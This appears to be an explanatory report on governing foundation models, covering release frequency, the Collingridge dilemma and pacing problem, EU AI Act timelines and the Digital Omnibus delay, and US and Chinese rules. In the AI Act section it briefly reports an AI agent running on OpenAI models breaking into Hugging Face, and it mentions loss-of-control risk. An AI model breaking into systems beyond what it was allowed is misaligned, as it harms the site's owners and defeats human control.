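# Governing fast-moving foundation models: the pace of releases and the pull between near-term harms and long-term risks

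## What foundation models are and why governing them poses a dilemma

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), choosing "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common base for many other systems. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time.

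Foundation models are hard to govern for two reasons. New models appear every few days or weeks, while laws take years to write and apply, so rules fall behind the models. Lawmakers and officials also have to divide their limited time, staff and political support between harms that AI causes today and larger dangers that more advanced systems may bring.

### How one model becomes thousands of products

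Developers build a foundation model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. During pre-training, the model then learns to predict missing pieces of this data, such as a hidden word in a sentence. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The missing pieces serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label billions of examples by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

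Developers then refine the model. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The developer or a customer then combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and a filter that blocks harmful content. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts. The distinction matters for law because a rule can apply to the model, to a system that contains it, or to a particular use of that system.

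Developers release foundation models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers reach the model through a website or an interface for other software. The developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, alter them and run the result. Nobody can recall such a model, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Developers also keep updating their systems after launch, so the version a regulator examines may differ from the one people are using six months later.

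Researchers can trace how open-weight models are reused. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Most of its eighteen direct derivatives were compressed copies, and only two had derivatives of their own. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* (2026), Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that roughly 180 to 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. These counts are a better guide to how widely a model's weights are reused than to how many people they affect, because a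 derivative is not always a product and many probably have few users.

Foundation models are widely shared mainly because of their cost. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that this cost pays off only if people use a model repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues call the result homogenization and describe it as both a strength and a liability, because everything that depends on the base model can benefit from its improvements but also inherits its defects.

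There is some evidence that models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. For two closely related Llama models from Meta, the figure was 97%. Models from rival companies also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A common base model therefore cannot fully explain the similarity, and overlapping training data is probably part of the cause. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice tests may also be an artefact,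 because if the answer key is wrong, strong models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés to see how shared errors between models could affect people. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job description, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants by independent lotteries, the share would have been about 0.3%. If every firm had used the same model, it would have been 75%, because all 20 would have interviewed the same quarter. The lottery gives a low baseline, because careful human recruiters would also agree in rejecting some unsuitable applicants. Still, an applicant whom one model misjudges has fewer chances elsewhere when other firms' models share the mistake.

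The same structure makes the base model an attractive place for a rule. A safeguard that its developer builds in can reach every product downstream, and regulators have few developers to watch because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. With open-weight models, however, rules are passed on less reliably than flaws. Laufer and colleagues found that developers changed the licence in about 15% of the parent-to-child steps they examined, mostly to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass the agreement on, yet when a derivative of a Gemma model listed a different licence, it was most often one with no such conditions. A derivative's description was also, on average, about half as long as its parent's. Developers chose these licence labels themselves, and a new label does not cancel the original terms, but a user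 several steps downstream may never learn of them.

Abilities can even spread to models that are not derived from the original. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it spreads abilities cheaply, including those of closed models.

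### Near-term harms and long-term risks

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or could cause immediately. Criminals use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail. People make sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people who did not consent to them. Screening software can discriminate, for instance by marking down qualified job applicants from one group. It is well established that such harms happen, but less clear how common and severe they are. Bengio and colleagues describe systematic data on fraud and intimate imagery as limited.

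Long-term risks are large-scale dangers that people expect from more advanced AI. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Another is that a model might help someone with little training build a biological or chemical weapon capable of killing many people. Much of the evidence for these risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory, because the harms have not occurred.

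The labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four distinctions that Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) separate in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Sexual deepfakes and loss of control are at opposite ends of nearly all four, which is why the labels seem natural. Weapons are harder to classify. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. The concern was about models already on the market, so "long-term" fits only in the sense that the danger is extreme and uncertain. Discrimination by today's software seems near-term, but if it shuts people out of work for years, the resulting inequality could last for generations.

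The labels can also hide what people are disagreeing about. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The AI researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. The labels are still useful shorthand, because researchers do fall roughly into two camps.

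### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The Collingridge dilemma thus combines an information problem with a power problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The wide use that reveals these effects also makes the technology hard to change.

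Foundation models have both problems acutely. Developers do not design most of a model's abilities directly. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a new task from a short description in plain language, an ability its makers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. Bommasani and colleagues add that it is harder to judge the effects of a model that strangers may adapt to unforeseen uses than those of a specific system on specific users. Once those adaptations exist, a change to the base model can disrupt many products, and if the weights are open, the change may never reach them. The two stages also overlap. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, so the technology is well entrenched, yet each new model arrives with abilities that nobody has fully identified.

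Collingridge saw some hope of control and looked for decisions that people could correct cheaply if they turned out badly. Genus and Stirling recount that this meant keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. The economics of foundation models mostly favour the opposite, a small number of costly, widely shared models.

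The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that technology was accelerating while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, regulators tied up in procedure and courts very slow. Some technologies then fall under obsolete rules, and others escape meaningful oversight altogether. Andrew Askland's introduction to the same volume, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), gives privacy law as an example. Drafters of privacy laws often write rules for current information technology, which has changed by the time the rules apply.

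Writers sometimes treat Collingridge's dilemma and the slowness of lawmaking as one idea, but either can occur without the other. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still face the dilemma, because it would not know what to write about a model whose effects nobody had seen. US food safety law is an example of the opposite case, in which lawmakers understood the problem but were slow to fix it. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found traces of possible carcinogens in most foods, which made the ban unworkable as written, but the courts held regulators to the text until Congress changed it in 1996. Everyone involved had known about the fault for decades.

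Tekla Emborg argues in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that a gap in speed can be closed either by making oversight faster or by slowing the technology's development or deployment. Faster oversight is politically easier, but it does little about missing knowledge and may lead governments to lock early guesses into law. Slowing the technology would also allow time to learn, but industry and politicians oppose it much more strongly. Carvão, Adler and colleagues observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that the pacing problem compounds the Collingridge dilemma. Slow lawmaking uses up the early period when change is still easy. This adds to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until action may come too late.

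### The main public bodies

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and researches their risks. US state legislatures write their own AI laws, and Carvão and colleagues note that state and federal lawmakers together have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the last few years, on subjects from discrimination to national security.

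## How often new models appear

People who follow AI often say that new foundation models arrive almost weekly. In 2026, that is roughly how often the leading developers together release flagship models. Releases are more frequent if every smaller variant is counted, and much less frequent for any single developer or if only models that become the most capable available are counted.

### What the counts include

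How often new models appear depends on what counts as a new model, as the releases of July 2026 show. The research organisation Epoch AI has scored 12 models released that month, or about one every two to three days. Three were sizes of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, released on the same day, and two other developers each released a pair. If each same-day family counts once, there were eight launches, each from a different developer, or about one every four days. If only models that set a new top score count, there were none, because none of the 12 beat Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June.

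Broad counts give the highest figures. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, wrote in August that labs release two new models every three days. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-generated report, counts 21 public language models released by ten major labs in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. Its figures come from a single online tracker, which may well have recorded recent models more completely than older ones.

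*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026, treating a family launched on one day as a single release. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to eight.

Few of these models take the lead in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year after its launch in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The time between new leaders also depends on the index. Keenable, using a different index, found an average gap of about 16 days at the end of 2025, while new leaders on Epoch's index arrived about six and a half weeks apart in the second half of that year. Some leads are too small to be certain. Claude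 Fable 5 scored 162.5 against 161.7 for the model it displaced, and each score could be off by about three points.

| What counts as a release | Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any public language model, ten labs (average gap) | Keenable | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days, to July |
| Flagships only, seven labs (average gap) | Segreto | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days, to mid-July |
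| New capability leaders (average of the last five gaps) | Keenable | – | 147 days at year's end | 16 days at year's end | 28 days in July |

Much of the industry's acceleration comes from new entrants. If eight companies each release a model every month or two, a new model appears nearly every week, even though no single company releases that often. Segreto calls this a composition effect and notes that including Alibaba, Mistral and two other developers would shorten the gaps between releases further.

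Some individual labs have still sped up considerably. Segreto puts Anthropic's average gap between releases at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's at 103, 52 and 35. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which excludes minor updates, finds a similar pattern. By June 2026 Anthropic was releasing about six major models a year, roughly triple its earlier rate, and OpenAI about five, more than double its earlier rate. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, held steady at about two. Google's rate was nearly flat through 2025 and rose only in the spring of 2026. The five labs SwiftAlerts counted released 17 major models in a year, or about one every three weeks.

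Both authors say Meta has released no frontier model since April 2025. That is at least debatable, because Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, with a score close to that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed by two updates over the summer. Google's pace also changed within months of these counts, so a regulator who had planned around either company's record would soon have been wrong.

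### Why developers release so often

A developer can refine the same base model many times without repeating the long pre-training stage. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its R1 model 25 days later. It made R1 by training V3's base model further, relying heavily on reinforcement learning. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on Epoch's index, nearly half of what the frontier now gains in a year.

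Segreto argues that developers used to save improvements for an annual flagship model and now release them as they are ready. A company can make that change only once, so this cannot keep halving the gaps between releases. The gaps would keep halving only if something else shortened them, such as faster training or automated research.

Developers also sell models in families, because customers want different balances of ability, speed and price. According to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Google, for example, announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains on his blog that Google offers Carbon for the hardest long projects and Hydrogen for fast everyday work, including the AI features in its search engine. From December,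 a million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) cost $4 with Carbon, $3 with Neon and $1.50 with Hydrogen.

The three releases were not equally large advances, though a tally would count them equally. Neon barely raised Google's best score, with 61 on the general-ability index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Carbon three weeks earlier. The firm called this a small gain, at about 17% lower cost per task. Hydrogen, a cheaper and less capable model, scored 54.

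Even the release dates are uncertain. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) puts the four launches between 13 October and 18 November, a span of just over five weeks. Sources probably differ because a model can be announced before it is generally available. Carbon, for instance, went to a group of cyber defenders two weeks before everyone else, according to Willison.

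Small models are also easier to improve. In the summer of 2026, Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, its line of small, fast models, in 106 days, while its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro missed a June deadline. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites reports that Flash needs less computing power to modify, so several research teams could try different approaches at once. Google had reportedly discarded candidates for the Pro model because they improved too little on Flash. Although Google was releasing models faster than ever, it trailed its rivals. The last of the four Flash models was Google's best at the time but ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis index.

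Competition makes it costly for labs to wait. Many business customers reach models through an interface that lets them switch suppliers easily. 商傳媒 reports that after Neon's launch, customers of OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, were spending more on Google's models than on OpenAI's. Segreto expects any lab that slows down to lose such revenue within a quarter. That is plausible, but Segreto gives no figures, and Google remained competitive despite the long delay to its flagship.

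### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Another possible cause, which matters more for governance, is that AI systems help to build their successors. Each generation could then shorten the wait for the next, and the pace could keep rising without more staff or money. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested in June 2026 that this was already visible in how often Anthropic and OpenAI released products. SwiftAlerts checked the idea against its counts and found the pattern, but noted that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. Release dates cannot show which cause is responsible, so the better evidence comes from inside the labs.

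Some evidence comes from Epoch AI (2026), which examined the work of OpenAI's programmers on Codex, the company's coding tool. The share of working days on which they completed code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Faster programming helps research, but it shortens the whole process only if programming was the bottleneck.

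AI accounts for more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's description of the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Google nevertheless credits AI with faster progress. Shao reports that when the company released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, it said long-running loops of AI agents had helped evaluate and refine its models. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, the industry's name for this use of AI, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Neither news report gives a figure for the time saved, and both statements came from a company with products to promote. AI could also be doing a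 large share of the work while the pace of progress stays steady, if each gain is harder to find than the last.

The best score on Epoch's index, an outside measure, rose in a roughly straight line between September 2024 and June 2026. A strong feedback effect would probably have made it rise faster over time.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support international work on ways to pace it deliberately. AI now writes most of Google's production code and appears to help OpenAI's programmers, but it is still unclear how much this speeds up the arrival of better models.

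### What a regulator needs to measure

For a regulator, the more useful figure is how much the best models improve each month. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, or a little over one a month. The trend for earlier kinds of model was six points a year. At the current rate, the best score would rise 28 points in two years, more than the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Using another method, Epoch AI also found a speed-up of about 90%, starting in April 2024.

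Neither trend line is precise. Epoch recalculates its index as it adds models and tests, so older scores change. The website Globaia, which charts the index, shows the leader at 174 in November 2026, but it shows GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's September data. Some of the apparent jump since the summer may come from the recalculation. Segreto prefers to measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably without help, and says it has been doubling about every seven months. This measure is easier to relate to real work, but the result depends on which tasks the testers choose and what they count as success.

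A general score can also hide the changes that matter most for safety. A model may improve only slightly overall yet pass an important safety threshold in one field, such as finding flaws in software. A model that sets no record can still spread an existing ability to many more people. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A regulator who watches only the most advanced models would miss when an ability becomes available in a model that is free to download.

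Release counts can miss a major change when a developer limits access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch reads the rise as a sign that AI is finding such flaws at scale, though the timing does not prove that Mythos caused it.

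## How long laws take to make and apply

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, came into force three years and three months after it was proposed. Its last rules will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. The United States and China have both made AI rules within months, but the American rules lasted less than 15 months, and China had to follow its first set with a second within a year.

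### The AI Act, date by date

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on a text. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known language model. The draft sorted AI systems by the risks of their use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and required disclosure about some others.

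The draft AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) lists that chapter among the changes that the Parliament and the Council made. They were still working on the law when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added the chapter late in the process. By the time the Act entered into force, other models had already overtaken GPT-4.

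| Date | Step | Time since proposal | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – | GPT-3 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| February 2025 | First eight bans apply | 3 years 9 months | OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months | OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
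| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months | Claude Fable 5 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 6 years 7 months | – |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 7 years 3 months | – |

The duties for general-purpose models began five days before OpenAI released GPT-5, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct problems and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

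The first test of these powers was an incident in July, shortly before they took effect, in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Several campaign groups wrote to EU leaders urging them to follow up with the stronger measures the Act allows, from evaluating models to removing them from the market.

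### Why the EU postponed part of its own law

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) entered into force and postponed them. It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores exams or assesses loans, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

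Late technical standards were a large part of the reason. The Act sets out duties in general terms, and standards turn them into procedures that companies can follow. A company that meets a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published, is also legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

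Many member states were also late in choosing the authorities that would supervise companies. In its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the two delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

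The Commission originally proposed a flexible start date. The stand-alone rules would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were ready, and no later than December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The Parliament's two lead negotiators wanted fixed dates instead, PPC Land reports in *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. The final law fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. Companies can now plan around a fixed date, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

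The postponement also widens an exemption. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. More products will qualify because companies have longer to launch them. The exemption may be worth less for products built on foundation models, which developers update often. Companies and regulators will probably argue over whether swapping in a newer base model counts as a significant design change.

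The Omnibus did not change the start dates for foundation models. Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later as planned. Duties to mark AI-generated content also began in August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for these providers, but the Parliament and the Council cut it to four months.

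They also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X under a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) links the investigation to sexually explicit manipulated images on X and the company's Grok tool. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and it took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the investigation opened. The ban probably took so little time because a bill amending the AI Act was already under negotiation and had to pass by August.

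The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. Companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce either. They also may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material unless they have taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the recitals, safeguards are judged against the state of the art, so the standard should rise as safeguards improve, without another amendment.

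Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Omnibus. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic: "Brussels only bought (itself) more time." The European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the changes went much too far. When the Commission announced the plan, Euronews (2025) found experts and members of the Parliament who regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier.

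Raposo's verdict is a little harsh, because the Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. For the remaining high-risk systems, however, it mainly allowed more time. The delay will have been worthwhile if the standards are finished before December 2027, but that is far from certain, since only one had been published by October 2026.

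### Faster rules in the United States and China

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the "rapid speed" of AI's progress as a reason for the United States to act. It set out eight principles for agencies to follow and covered both near-term harms, such as discrimination in hiring and housing, and long-term risks, such as models that could help non-experts make biological weapons.

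President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Act's first bans took effect 13 days later, although the Commission had proposed the Act two and a half years before Biden issued his order. The American rules were therefore issued and revoked before any of the European bans applied. A future president could revoke Executive Order 14409, a later order on AI, just as easily.

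China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can also issue rules without going through a legislature. On 25 November 2022 it released rules requiring providers of "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters media, to label synthetic content. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT soon made the rules inadequate and their vocabulary obsolete.

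China's regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force on 15 August, only about four months later. The public had roughly a month to comment on the draft, which left outsiders little time to study how the duties would work in practice. They also had no parliamentary debate in which to press their objections. The measures are officially "interim", though, which suggests the regulator expected to revise them.

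In the EU, by contrast, negotiations were still open when ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers could add a chapter on foundation models to the bill. If they had worked as fast as the Chinese regulator, they would probably have passed an AI law without one and then had to amend it.

### Where the time goes

Drafting and negotiation took the most time in the AI Act's early years. The Commission set out its ideas in a white paper in February 2020 and published a proposal 14 months later. The Parliament and the Council then took a little over three years to agree on the text and sign it. The Omnibus was far quicker. The Commission proposed it about five weeks after it stopped collecting evidence from the public, and the amendment was in force 250 days after the proposal.

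PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying that the deal showed "politics can move just as quickly as technology". That overstates the speed of politics, because much of the Omnibus postponed rules. It is easier to agree on a delay than on new duties, especially when companies would otherwise have to meet requirements nobody has fully explained. A first law on a new technology will probably always take longer, and hurrying this stage would sacrifice the most scrutiny.

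More time could be saved on standards. The Commission could write temporary technical requirements itself, which EU law calls common specifications, while the standards bodies finish their work. This would be faster but would rely more on the Commission's own expertise. An earlier start alone would not have solved the problem, because the Commission had already asked for standards before the Act was final.

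The rules for foundation models suggest that a law can sometimes start without standards. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, although the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which offers practical guidance but gives those who follow it no presumption that they comply. This approach works better for a few large developers with legal departments than for thousands of small companies that make or use hiring software.

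Developing standards faster could also make it harder for outsiders to see how they are made, which is already a complaint. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, pressed the Commission to make this process more open.

Companies also need transition periods to change their products and train their staff. The faster new models are released, the more the technology changes during that time. If a new flagship model appears every 11 days on average, an interval between Segreto's figures for 2025 and 2026, an 18-month transition period would span about 50 releases.

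Most of those models would be modest improvements or attempts to catch up with a rival. If each leader on Epoch AI's index kept first place for the median seven weeks, the lead would change about 11 times in the same 18 months. That is still a lot of change for a rule whose details had to be fixed before the period began.

Shorter transitions are possible where companies are well prepared or the change is simple. Companies had a little over four months between the Omnibus's entry into force and the start of the nudifier ban. Large AI developers could probably meet most new duties faster than small businesses. Niestadt notes that small and medium-sized companies asked the Commission for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law, so better support might also shorten the time they need.

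The most avoidable delay was in setting up the authorities. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the bodies that would supervise companies and approve independent testers. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine countries had named both types of authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had done so in part, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither.

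Spain shows how long a small remaining step can take. It created an AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, but in June 2026 it still had only a draft law to name the second authority. The speed of AI had little to do with these delays, since governments had known the deadline for a year and could have prepared while the Act was still under negotiation.

The Commission also received its powers before it had all the staff it wants to use them. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models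 alone. Hiring is one of the few sources of delay that money can directly reduce, although the EU also has to compete with AI companies for specialists.

### What slow lawmaking protects

Some of the time spent making a law goes into studying what it would do. EU institutions have agreed that major proposals should generally come with an impact assessment, a study of the likely effects of the available options. The Commission did not carry out a separate one for the Omnibus because it considered the amendments technical. Niestadt reports that not everyone accepted this and describes the consultations as "quite brief". The call for evidence was open for four weeks, about as long as the Chinese regulator's consultation, and closed before a proposal was available.

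The Commission estimated that businesses would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that came from softening a duty to train staff in the use of AI, and between €68 million and €204 million came from postponing the high-risk rules. A full assessment would also have considered the effects on people such as job applicants and borrowers who have to wait longer for protection. Slower procedures give these people, and the organisations that represent them, a better chance to be heard before the decision.

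Procedure also protects the companies that face the rules. A regulator that can fine a developer 3% of its turnover or take its product off the market has a lot of power over that company. The Omnibus therefore limits how the AI Office may demand information, inspect premises and impose fines on providers of the AI systems it supervises, and gives those providers procedural rights. Writing such safeguards takes time, but a regulator without them risks losing in court and having to start again.

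A law that took years to negotiate is usually harder to discard than an order signed by one person. The Omnibus needed the approval of both the Council and the Parliament, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the Parliament's vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. Still, the EU took only a little over eight months from proposal to law to postpone some of the Act's most important rules, finishing less than a week before they were due to apply. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than necessary, while those that had waited saved it. A company deciding when to prepare for December 2027 now has some reason to wait in case the EU postpones the rules again.

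## Why legal definitions and thresholds go out of date

Laws usually identify powerful foundation models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Terms such as "new model" and "placing on the market" also go out of date, because developers constantly revise their models and run them internally before release.

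### Why laws count computing

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change.

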